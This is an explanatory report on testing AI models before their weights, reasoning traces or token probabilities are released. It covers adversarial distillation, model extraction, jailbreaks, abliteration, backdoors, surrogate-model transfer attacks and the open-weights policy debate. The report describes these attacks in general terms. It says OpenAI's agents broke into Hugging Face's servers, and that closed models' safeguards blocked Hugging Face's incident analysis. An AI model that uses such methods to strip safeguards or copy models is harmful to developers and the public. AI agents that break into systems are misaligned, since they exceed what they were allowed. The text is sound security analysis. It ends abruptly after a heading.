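# Testing AI models for copying and attack before their internals are released

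## What model internals are and how models are copied or manipulated

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test them before release for many kinds of failure. Some of these tests check whether an outsider could use what the developer is about to disclose to copy the model or make it break the developer's rules.

A model's internals are everything about it beyond its final answers: the probabilities behind each word, the text it produces while working on a problem, its design, and the numbers it consists of. How much of this outsiders can see varies widely. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders can only send it requests and may get back only finished answers. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run.

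### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer's arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that training has adjusted. During training, a program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, then nudges every weight in the direction that would have raised that probability. Together, these directions are called the gradient. Attackers can also use gradients to find the change in an input that most changes the output.

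The last layer gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text is "The kettle is" and the vocabulary contains only "boiling", "empty" and "broken", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If all three logits were higher by 10, the probabilities would be the same, so someone who sees only the probabilities can work out the differences between the logits but not their actual values.

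Providers that disclose token probabilities usually give them as logarithms. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial services, including OpenAI's, offer these log probabilities for a limited number of the most likely tokens, and others offer none.

Many recent models also produce a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates the trace as ordinary tokens, in the same way as the answer, so a provider that wants to hide it has to remove it before replying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, calls such text "protected reasoning" and explains that it is hidden because it can contain information that the final answer omits, which makes it valuable for training another model. This information includes abandoned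 approaches and corrections.

### The levels of disclosure

The table sets out what a developer can disclose, roughly from least to most.

| What outsiders get | What a legitimate user gains | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Ordinary use of the model | It can close accounts or end the service, but users keep the answers they have saved |
| Reasoning summaries | A rough account of how the model reached its answer | Yes, for future requests |
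| Token probabilities | A measure of the model's confidence from a single run | Yes, for future requests; it can also limit them to a few top tokens |
| Full reasoning traces | Early sight of an automated task going wrong | Yes, for future requests, but saved traces remain usable as training data |
| Fine-tuning access (further training on the user's own data, through the provider's service) | A model fitted to a particular job | Yes; the altered model stays on the provider's computers |
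| Weights | Freedom to run, study and change the model without the provider | No |

Token probabilities can reveal in one query what would otherwise take several. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested how models sort research pitches into four grades. It drew eight answers per pitch from reasoning models. For models whose services returned token probabilities, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model, one pass per pitch was enough because the probabilities of the grade labels showed how the model divided its confidence. The paper also describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on records from the relevant fields through OpenAI's service, without access to its weights.

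Users argue that they need reasoning traces to supervise models. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, concedes that traces are not fully reliable, but argues that they are often the first sign that an autonomous process has gone wrong, and that hiding them lets a bad process run longer unnoticed. This is a developer's opinion without supporting measurements, but it is plausible. A summary is a weaker substitute because it may leave out the warning sign.

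Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, benefited from access to model weights in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. It turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because, CBS News reports, the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

The last column of the table matters most for testing. A provider can repair a hosted service. When the security firm Xint found a way to get raw reasoning out of OpenAI's service, OpenAI closed the gap on 23 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The repair prevented further extraction, though it could not affect text that had already been taken. A developer cannot repair released weights in this way, because everyone who has the old version keeps it even if the developer publishes a better one. *Beyond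 the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, says that open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released, and that others can retrain them to get round their safeguards. Their misuse is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which cites the International AI Safety Report of February 2026.

Security researchers use a coarser scale. Black-box access means that a person can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means access to the weights, and through them to the gradients and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the layers pass along). Grey-box access lies between the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the levels a little differently from the table. It counts raw reasoning traces as black-box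 access, presumably because a trace is still output text, and token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Neither order is strict, since a service can offer probabilities and hide its traces, or the reverse. Only access to the weights includes all the other kinds, because whoever holds the weights can compute every logit, read every trace and fine-tune at will.

Definitions of a white-box attacker also differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by what they know, and its white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model. By that standard, someone who downloads an open-weight model is often only a grey-box attacker. The looser definition, which requires only access to the weights, fits language models better because few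 developers publish all their training data.

### Copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most of it is legitimate. Companies ordinarily use it to compress their own large models into ones that fit on a phone, cost less to run or respond faster, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. AI companies also like distillation because it is efficient. A teacher can give feedback on every token the student produces, whereas reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, may give a single number for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds this argument in every lab's account. The teacher and student can also be copies of the same model. Cursor, a maker of coding software, trains its Composer 2.5 by giving one copy a hint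 and training the other copy, which doesn't get the hint, towards the same output.

Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. It uses the same technique as permitted distillation, and much of the traffic looks the same when requests are viewed individually, which makes it hard to detect. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power they have. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such campaigns against their models in September 2026.

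Model extraction broadly means recovering a model's parameters, hidden text or behaviour through queries. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for recovering details of the architecture or parameters. For example, Charnock and colleagues note from earlier work that token probabilities can reveal the length of the lists of numbers that a model passes between its layers. This narrower definition separates extraction from distillation, which produces a student model that behaves somewhat like its teacher but has its own weights and may be far smaller.

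Both differ from breaking into a computer to steal a file of weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the campaign's operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Locks, passwords and staff vetting protect a weight file, but a developer with excellent information security can still lose a lot through its public interface.

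The distinction is not always clear. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven types of attack. One of them disturbs a computer's memory chips to infer what they hold, and the guide matches it to NIST's entry for model extraction. But that attack requires running a program on the same machine as the model, which someone who only sends queries cannot do, so whoever runs the data centre is responsible for defending against it.

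### Manipulation

Manipulation means making a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. The most common method is prompting. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets past a model's refusals. It requires only black-box access and does not change the weights.

People can also manipulate a model by changing its weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and further training can undo them. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. A related procedure, which hobbyists call abliteration, removes the tendency to refuse. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". That count doesn't show how many of the models are distinct or capable, but the practice is clearly not rare. Separate programs called classifiers also protect hosted models by screening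 requests and replies. They run on the provider's computers, so a person who runs downloaded weights can leave them out.

Backdoors differ in that the victim is usually another user. An attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears in the input, and then does what the attacker wants. In image recognition, the signal can be a small square of white pixels. Vassilev and colleagues also call such a modification a trojan, and stress that the signal must be rare in normal use, or people would notice the backdoor. When weights are open, a stranger can download a model, plant a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version.

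### How copying and manipulation connect

Attackers can use a copy of a model to develop attacks on the original. In the method Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker first trains a substitute model, often called a surrogate, sometimes using scores that the target returns to queries. The attacker then uses white-box access to the surrogate, including its gradients, to search for inputs that make it fail, and tries those inputs on the target. Many of them work there too, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between kinds of input. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email filter by building a model that imitated it and studying how the imitation behaved.

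Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which sort images or emails, and it does not settle how well attacks transfer between large language models. Attackers also don't always need a copy of the target. Some researchers trained groups of surrogates without querying the target, and others attack the target directly. How a direct attack works also depends on what the target discloses. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. An attacker who sees only the final decision has to search along the decision boundary by trial and error.

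A second connection is that copying can make manipulation unnecessary. If a student model learns a teacher model's skill at finding software flaws but not its refusals, the copier has no safeguards to defeat. The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI both base their safety case against adversarial distillation on this possibility. The companies behind these statements also have a commercial interest in stopping copies, which is a reason to look for evidence that skills do transfer without refusals. Manipulation can in turn be a means of copying, as it was for the operators OpenAI caught in 2026.

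### Who does the testing

Red-teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Developers do most of it themselves. OpenAI, for instance, used automated attackers to test whether its models would reveal their hidden reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also evaluates models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Japan has had its own institute since February 2024. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate new models by agreement with developers. Security firms such as Xint look for flaws on their own initiative and report them, and Xint received a $6,000 reward for doing so.

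Charnock and colleagues found that these outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and have days with a model when they need weeks. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have reason to be cautious, because giving testers access discloses information about the model, and an evaluator who sees token probabilities could work out parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly contain this risk, for example by letting evaluators run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

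They are concerned with dangerous capabilities in general, but limited access is the biggest problem for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. An evaluator with black-box access to such a model can try fewer attacks before release than anyone who downloads it can on the first day.

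## The case for testing before disclosure

Two companies that publish weights have explained at length why a developer should test first. OpenAI did so in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Thinking Machines, a newer company, followed in July 2026, after releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the founder of Thinking Machines, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

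Neither company opposes open weights. Their arguments for testing, and what OpenAI and others have written about distillation, provide four reasons to test before release. First, nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Second, a provider can repair a hosted service but not a file on someone else's computer. Third, only the developer has full access to the model before release. Fourth, a student model can acquire its teacher's capabilities without the teacher's safeguards.

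### Four reasons to test first

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release "irreversible" and warns that "once weights are public, anyone can use them, including bad actors." Its example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. If anyone could download such a model, defenders might find and patch flaws before attackers found them, or attackers might exploit flaws across large numbers of unpatched systems. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger, but it concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. That conclusion depends on irreversibility, because a developer that could withdraw a model might reasonably publish it and see what happened.

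Irreversibility also affected how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that because OpenAI can't meaningfully intervene after publishing weights, they put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to what people could already do. They find "one key flaw" in the usual test, which measures how often the released model refuses unsafe prompts: a determined attacker will train that model further. They instead used malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to be as capable of harm as they can make it. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can gather specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption matters because an attacker who could build one would gain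 little from the release.

The provider of a hosted service can repair it for every user at once, including those who would rather not have the repair. In July 2026, researchers took the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attach to their models' replies and got a weaker model from the same provider to write it out in plain text. After the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. A provider can also remove users. Each week OpenAI acts against thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts it links to attempts to copy its models, as the Spanish outlet OKdiario reported in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

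A corrected version of a downloaded model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users of ordinary software usually install a security patch because it protects them from somebody else, but someone who wants to misuse a model gains nothing from a version that refuses more, and will keep the old one. This argument is weaker for backdoors and other weaknesses that harm the user, because users then have a reason to update.

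Before release, a developer can test a model with resources that outsiders lack. Wallace and colleagues could use OpenAI's best internal training methods, its private biology datasets and a near-final version of the model before any outsider had the weights. But the main advantage of testing before release is that the developer can still respond to a weakness by retraining the model, delaying it or keeping it on its own servers. After release, anyone who finds the weakness can use it, and warning the public also helps attackers find it.

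One drawback of exclusive access is that few people examine the model. Thinking Machines acknowledges that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. A developer can reduce this problem by inviting outsiders to test before release, as Thinking Machines did with four organisations, but fewer people will take part than would examine a popular model once it is public.

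The fourth reason extends the case to hosted models. The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI both fear that a copy will lack the original's safeguards, and OpenAI explains how this could happen even if the original never answers a dangerous request. A copy trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. The copier collects few refusals, so the copy gets little training in refusing, and it runs without the original's classifiers. The copier still has the copy after the provider closes their account.

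The argument is stronger for tests that find flaws the provider can fix. For example, a test can show that an interface leaks hidden reasoning, and the provider can then close the leak. But testing can't stop someone from copying a model by training on the answers it is meant to give. The provider can only respond to that kind of copying by watching for suspicious patterns of use, limiting access or withholding the model.

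### When a test is worth its cost

These reasons don't justify every possible test. Testing takes money, computing power and time, and a delay also deprives users of the model. A simple calculation shows when a test is worth it. Let

- p be the chance that the model has a serious weakness,
- s the chance that the test finds the weakness if there is one,
- L the loss if attackers exploit it,
- F the cost of fixing it or holding the model back, and
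- c the cost of the test, including any delay.

Without the test, the expected loss is p × L. With the test, the developer always pays c. There is a p × s chance that the test finds a weakness, which then costs F to deal with, and a p × (1 − s) chance that the test misses one, which then costs L. The test is therefore worthwhile when

c + p × s × F + p × (1 − s) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × s × (L − F) > c.

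The left-hand side is the expected saving from the test. In the environmental economics paper *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) state the general principle that it isn't worth paying more for information than its expected value.

In this invented example, the chance of a serious weakness is 10% (p = 0.1), the test finds 60% of such weaknesses (s = 0.6), fixing one costs $5 million (F = 5) and the test costs $2 million (c = 2). The three cases below differ only in the size of the loss, also in millions of dollars.

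| Case | L | Expected saving, p × s × (L − F) | More than the test's cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, counting everyone's losses | 100 | 5.7 | Yes |
| A hosted service that the provider can repair quickly | 10 | 0.3 | No |
| Published weights, counting only the developer's fifth of the losses | 20 | 0.9 | No |

Testing the published weights costs 2 and saves 5.7 on average, so it is worthwhile. The same test on the hosted service would cost more than it saves, because the provider can stop most of the damage after the first attacks. It would be worthwhile only if the loss were above about 38.

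In the last row, the model and the danger are the same as in the first, but people outside the company bear four-fifths of the loss. They include the owners of computers that criminals attack with the model's help. The developer pays the full 2 for the test and saves only 0.9 by running it, so a developer that considers only its own accounts will skip a test that is worthwhile for society as a whole, even if it is careful and judges the danger correctly. In this example, the test is worthwhile for the developer only if it bears at least 38% of the loss.

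The table's values for weights and hosted services differ because a later repair can prevent more of the damage in one case than in the other. If a leak from a hosted service lets a rival train a capable student model without safeguards, the provider can't undo that either, so L could be much closer to 100 than to 10.

The calculation assumes that attackers will exploit any weakness the test misses, that the test raises no false alarms, and that the developer deals with any weakness the test finds.

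False alarms matter little when a fix is cheap. Suppose the test wrongly reports a weakness in 10% of sound models. With F = 5, this adds an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, and the saving for published weights falls only from 5.7 to 5.25. False alarms matter much more if the only remedy is to withhold a valuable model, at a cost of 50. Of every 100 models, the test would correctly report 6 and wrongly report 9, so a report would be right only 40% of the time. Releasing a model after such a report would bring an expected loss of 40, less than the cost of withholding it, so the developer would do better to ignore the report, and the test wouldn't be worth paying for. People who think withholding models is very costly therefore have a reason to demand accurate tests, or to prefer tests for problems a developer can fix.

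The second assumption, that the developer will act on what the test finds, can fail when a company has already announced a release date. The test is worth nothing if the developer would release the model regardless of the result. If the developer acts on only a third of the weaknesses it finds, the expected saving for published weights falls to 1.9, just below the cost of the test.

### Releasing first and fixing later

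Software companies have long faced a similar choice. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that can either remove bugs before selling a program or sell it early and patch it later. A patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million, because each extra copy costs almost nothing to send out. A larger market therefore makes it more attractive to release early with more bugs and patch later. Makers of physical goods don't have this incentive, because they have to repair each item separately.

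Early release isn't necessarily bad for the public. In the model, a monopolist releases its program later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, presumably because it sells to fewer people than would be ideal and so has fewer users over whom to spread the cost of patches. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) find that when two firms compete, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the firm spends more on patches.

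*Patching the Cloud* (2015) offers the closest parallel to the choice between hosted models and published weights. It compares software that a vendor runs for its customers with software that customers run themselves. In its model, a vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of defects, yet does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them.

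This supports the second row of the table. A provider that releases a hosted model after modest testing and fixes it while it is in use may be acting sensibly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to released weights, because it depends on patches reaching the copies that do the damage. The customers in *Patching the Cloud* who run their own software want patches, unlike someone who downloaded a model to misuse it. Without patches that work, the main economic argument for releasing early with known or suspected flaws fails, though users still lose something by waiting.

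The parallel is also limited because *Patching the Cloud* is about how vendors and users share the cost of defects, and many possible victims of a misused model are neither. They can't respond to the risk by refusing to buy the model or demanding a lower price, so the software market gives vendors much less reason to care about their losses than about customers' losses.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

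Environmental economists have studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building over a valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, show that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of a project and justify some restriction on it. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

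Fisher and Hanemann's two-period model fits the release of weights well. Suppose a developer can publish an AI model's weights now or wait three months to learn whether the AI model is dangerous. Publishing now brings a benefit of 4 during those three months. After that, the release brings a benefit of 30 if the AI model is safe (a 90% chance) or a loss of 70 if it is dangerous.

A developer that considers only averages expects 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 from the later period. Because this is positive, it publishes at once to gain the extra 4, for an expected total of 24. A developer that waits and learns whether the model is safe will publish only if it is, for an expected benefit of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Waiting is therefore better by 3. The information is worth 7, the difference between 27 and 20, because it lets the developer avoid a 10% chance of losing 70.

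Fisher and Hanemann describe a common error in cost-benefit analysis. Analysts replace an uncertain quantity with its average and so ignore that they could learn more before they decide. The error always makes waiting look worse than it is.

Waiting isn't always right. If the benefit of the first three months were 10 instead of 4, publishing at once would be worth 30 and waiting only 27. Arrow and Fisher likewise noted that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but the decision-maker must still weigh the remaining benefits against the costs. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes what people give up by waiting as a premium for staying flexible while they learn. For a developer, that premium is the cost of the tests plus whatever users and the company lose through the delay.

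The example also assumes that three months of waiting will reveal the truth. Waiting reveals very little about a model unless someone tests it during that time, so the argument for waiting is weaker when the tests are less reliable.

### Opening a model in stages

While a model stays inside the company, testers can measure what it can do, but they can only guess what millions of people will try to do with it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information available through separate research from information available only by going ahead with a project. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is any oil. When information comes only from going ahead, the case for doing at least some of the project becomes stronger. How much stronger depends on how quickly the first steps produce the information.

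Thinking Machines proposes a sequence of steps that a developer can mostly reverse. It wants weights to become public eventually where that is safe, because open models spread the ability to develop AI beyond a few laboratories and let outsiders inspect and revise the choices made in training. It also thinks that releasing the same model does less harm if organisations have already patched their systems and can detect attacks. In the calculation above, better defences reduce L, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe enough later.

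Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models in order to prepare, but that each extension of access also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. It proposes starting with people the developer has vetted. Security teams would first send requests to the model to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available to a small group of trusted organisations before any public release. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the provider's computers to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could have white-box access to study how it fails. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights.

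At each step, the developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and use what it learns to decide on the next. The sequence may end without publication, but it has to move quickly, because defences built with an old model may do little against a much better one.

Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful as an intermediate step. Thinking Machines concedes that it allows more misuse than ordinary requests do, since users can change how the model behaves, but the provider can monitor users and end their access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest here because it runs such a service, Tinker. The technical point is still sound, because a developer that finds a serious problem at this stage can decide not to release the model's internals.

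People who plan serious crimes may avoid a service that records their requests and wait for the weights. If a trial period of monitored use reveals little misuse, the model could be safe, or the most dangerous users could have stayed away. Developers would still need to use malicious fine-tuning to test what an attacker could do with the weights.

Thinking Machines also hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, or what should make the developer pause. It promises a more detailed framework, but until it publishes one, a company could follow the general advice and still release almost anything, because the company itself would decide what the evidence supports.

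### When nobody knows the numbers

A sceptic can object that this argument depends on quantities nobody knows. Developers have no established figure for the chance that a new model has a serious weakness. The possible losses range from bad press to catastrophe, and serious attacks using language models are too recent to have a long record.

Wallace and colleagues admit that even the chance of their own tests finding a weakness is uncertain. Their training data were fairly small and contained no real examples of newly discovered software flaws. Their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error several percentage points wide.

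A developer needs to know only whether the expected saving is more than the cost of the test. Rough figures often make that clear, even though the objection is right that the calculation can't produce a precise answer. In the example with L = 100, testing is worthwhile if the chance of a serious weakness is above 3.5%. If the loss could be 1,000, a chance above about 0.34% is enough. A developer that refuses to test is also relying on an estimate that the chance is below the threshold, and without testing it has little basis for that estimate.

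Developers can also plant known weaknesses in a copy of the model and count how many the testers find, which gives an estimate of s, at least for weaknesses of that type. They can run cheap tests first and pay for expensive ones only if the cheap ones raise suspicion.

The estimate of s also matters after the test. Suppose again that the chance of a serious weakness is 10%. If a test that finds 60% of weaknesses finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If a test that finds only 20% of weaknesses finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%, and the developer learns little. This is why Wallace and colleagues' criticism of refusal tests matters. When an attacker will fine-tune the model, s is close to zero for a test of whether the released version refuses, however many prompts the testers try.

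The size of the loss is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the calculation can mislead because someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify any test, however unlikely it is. With a 0.1% chance of a serious weakness, the test in the example is not worthwhile if the loss is 1,000 but clearly worthwhile if it is 10,000. A developer can't determine which figure is right by experimenting on the model alone.

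OpenAI and Thinking Machines both assessed marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible without it. Testers can estimate this by comparing a new model with existing ones on the same tasks, which is much easier than predicting the total harm a model will do. Both companies found little added risk and published their models' weights. Thinking Machines also considered whether its model would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, since a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals.

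Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases could make open models highly dangerous. They therefore recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk, even though the comparison was meant to avoid estimating it.

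## The cases for open release and for withholding

In July 2026, some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which included most of the strongest open models. Technology companies responded with a public letter defending open weights. Three days later, the head of Anthropic disputed part of the letter.

The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. According to Lichtenberg (2026), it had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first shared it. By 3 August it had more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, even though both mostly offer closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn money whichever model their customers run, and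 start-ups want models they don't have to pay for. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on.

### The security argument for openness

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue for publishing because it lets smaller organisations build on models they couldn't afford to train, and lets customers avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that openness improves security. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. Many independent teams can look for and fix flaws in an open model, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models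 support much of the economy, a fault in one of them harms everyone who relies on it.

Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can't expect to hide the design of its cipher for long, but it can easily change a key. Cryptographers now routinely publish their designs so that others can look for mistakes.

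By Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard that works only while attackers can't see the weights is a poor one. But the principle still requires a secret key, and weights are like a key because whoever has them can use the whole model. Unlike an old key, which stops working once it is replaced, published or stolen weights work forever.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire begins with two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer scientists and "loose lips sink ships" from wartime posters. He argues that whether disclosure helps depends on how much it tells attackers that they would not otherwise have known, and how much it improves the defence. This gives four cases, shown here with an example of each.

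| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the code of a widely used program | Public domain: a street map that anyone can buy |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: details of a current attack, sent to other likely victims | Military: the location of a minefield |

Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but those who can keep coming back will learn where it is. Hackers can easily attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption again and again, so secrecy protects these less well than it protects a military base. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and needs only one copy. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker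 lacks continuous access (recorded in Aitel 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*).

Both arguments are right about AI models, but in different cases. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try a million jailbreaks in private, while someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the provider, which may notice and close the account. Hiding how a safeguard works is therefore almost useless once the weights are public. It helps a little on a hosted service, though attackers can open new accounts and try again.

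Where a set of weights belongs in Swire's table depends on the model. A small chatbot much like dozens already available belongs in the public domain. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders a lot. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus might be closer to the map of the minefield.

### Counting only the added risk

Supporters of open release make a marginal-risk argument: for most models, publishing the weights tells attackers little they couldn't already find out. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the steps this argument requires in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone who claims that open models increase a danger should first describe the threat, then establish how serious it is and how well existing defences work without open models. They should then show how much risk open models add and how hard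 it would be to defend against that added risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. With search engines and older models, 20 would succeed, and with a new model, 23 would. Testing only the new model would show it helping 23 attackers, but releasing it would add only 3 successful attacks. If defenders could use the same model to stop 5 of the 23, publishing it would make people safer.

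The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also assessed marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then and recommended that the government monitor the risks so it could act later. Both works came out long before Claude Mythos Preview, so their conclusions about the evidence are out of date, but assessing marginal risk is still useful.

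### What closed models cost defenders

The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights a recent example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The work required sending these models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

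Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and kept the attack data and credentials there. The company completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct events when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

Nvidia concluded from this that defenders respond less effectively, just when speed matters most, if they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced models themselves. It made this argument when it launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face was more cautious, advising other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident but adding that this was not an argument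 against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need some capable open model. It is much weaker evidence that developers should publish their most powerful ones, because GLM-5.2 was good enough and already available. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are closed, also have programmes through which organisations can apply for looser cyber safeguards. These could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack, but the company would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside provider during the break-in.

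### What closed models cost researchers

Safety researchers outside the large companies have similar complaints. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from the summer of 2026, warns of a growing gap between the models that employees can use and those available to outsiders. Its author had seen no outside safety researchers complain about safeguards, and so expected safeguards to add little to this gap. Several readers then complained. One called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for their research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. Another, who does strategy research at a group called Forethought, said Claude Fable had blocked their work fairly often over about five days. These are anecdotes from people who want more access, and nobody in the discussion measured how much research was lost.

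Another reader distinguished using a model to do research from studying the model itself. Researchers who only want help with their work can usually manage with final answers, but those who study how a model behaves may need to fine-tune it, look at its internals or write the beginning of its reply.

Hiding a model's reasoning mainly affects people who study models. For example, a researcher might plant a misleading hint in a question to see whether it appears in the model's reasoning. If the provider shows only a summary and the hint is missing, the researcher can't tell whether it was absent from the full reasoning or only from the summary. Outsiders have to trust the provider's studies of how well reasoning traces reflect what determines an answer. They could study open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read, but the results may not apply to the strongest closed models. A provider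 could reduce this problem by showing full traces to approved researchers, who are far fewer than its customers and easier to monitor for copying.

### Why a model may be harder to patch than software

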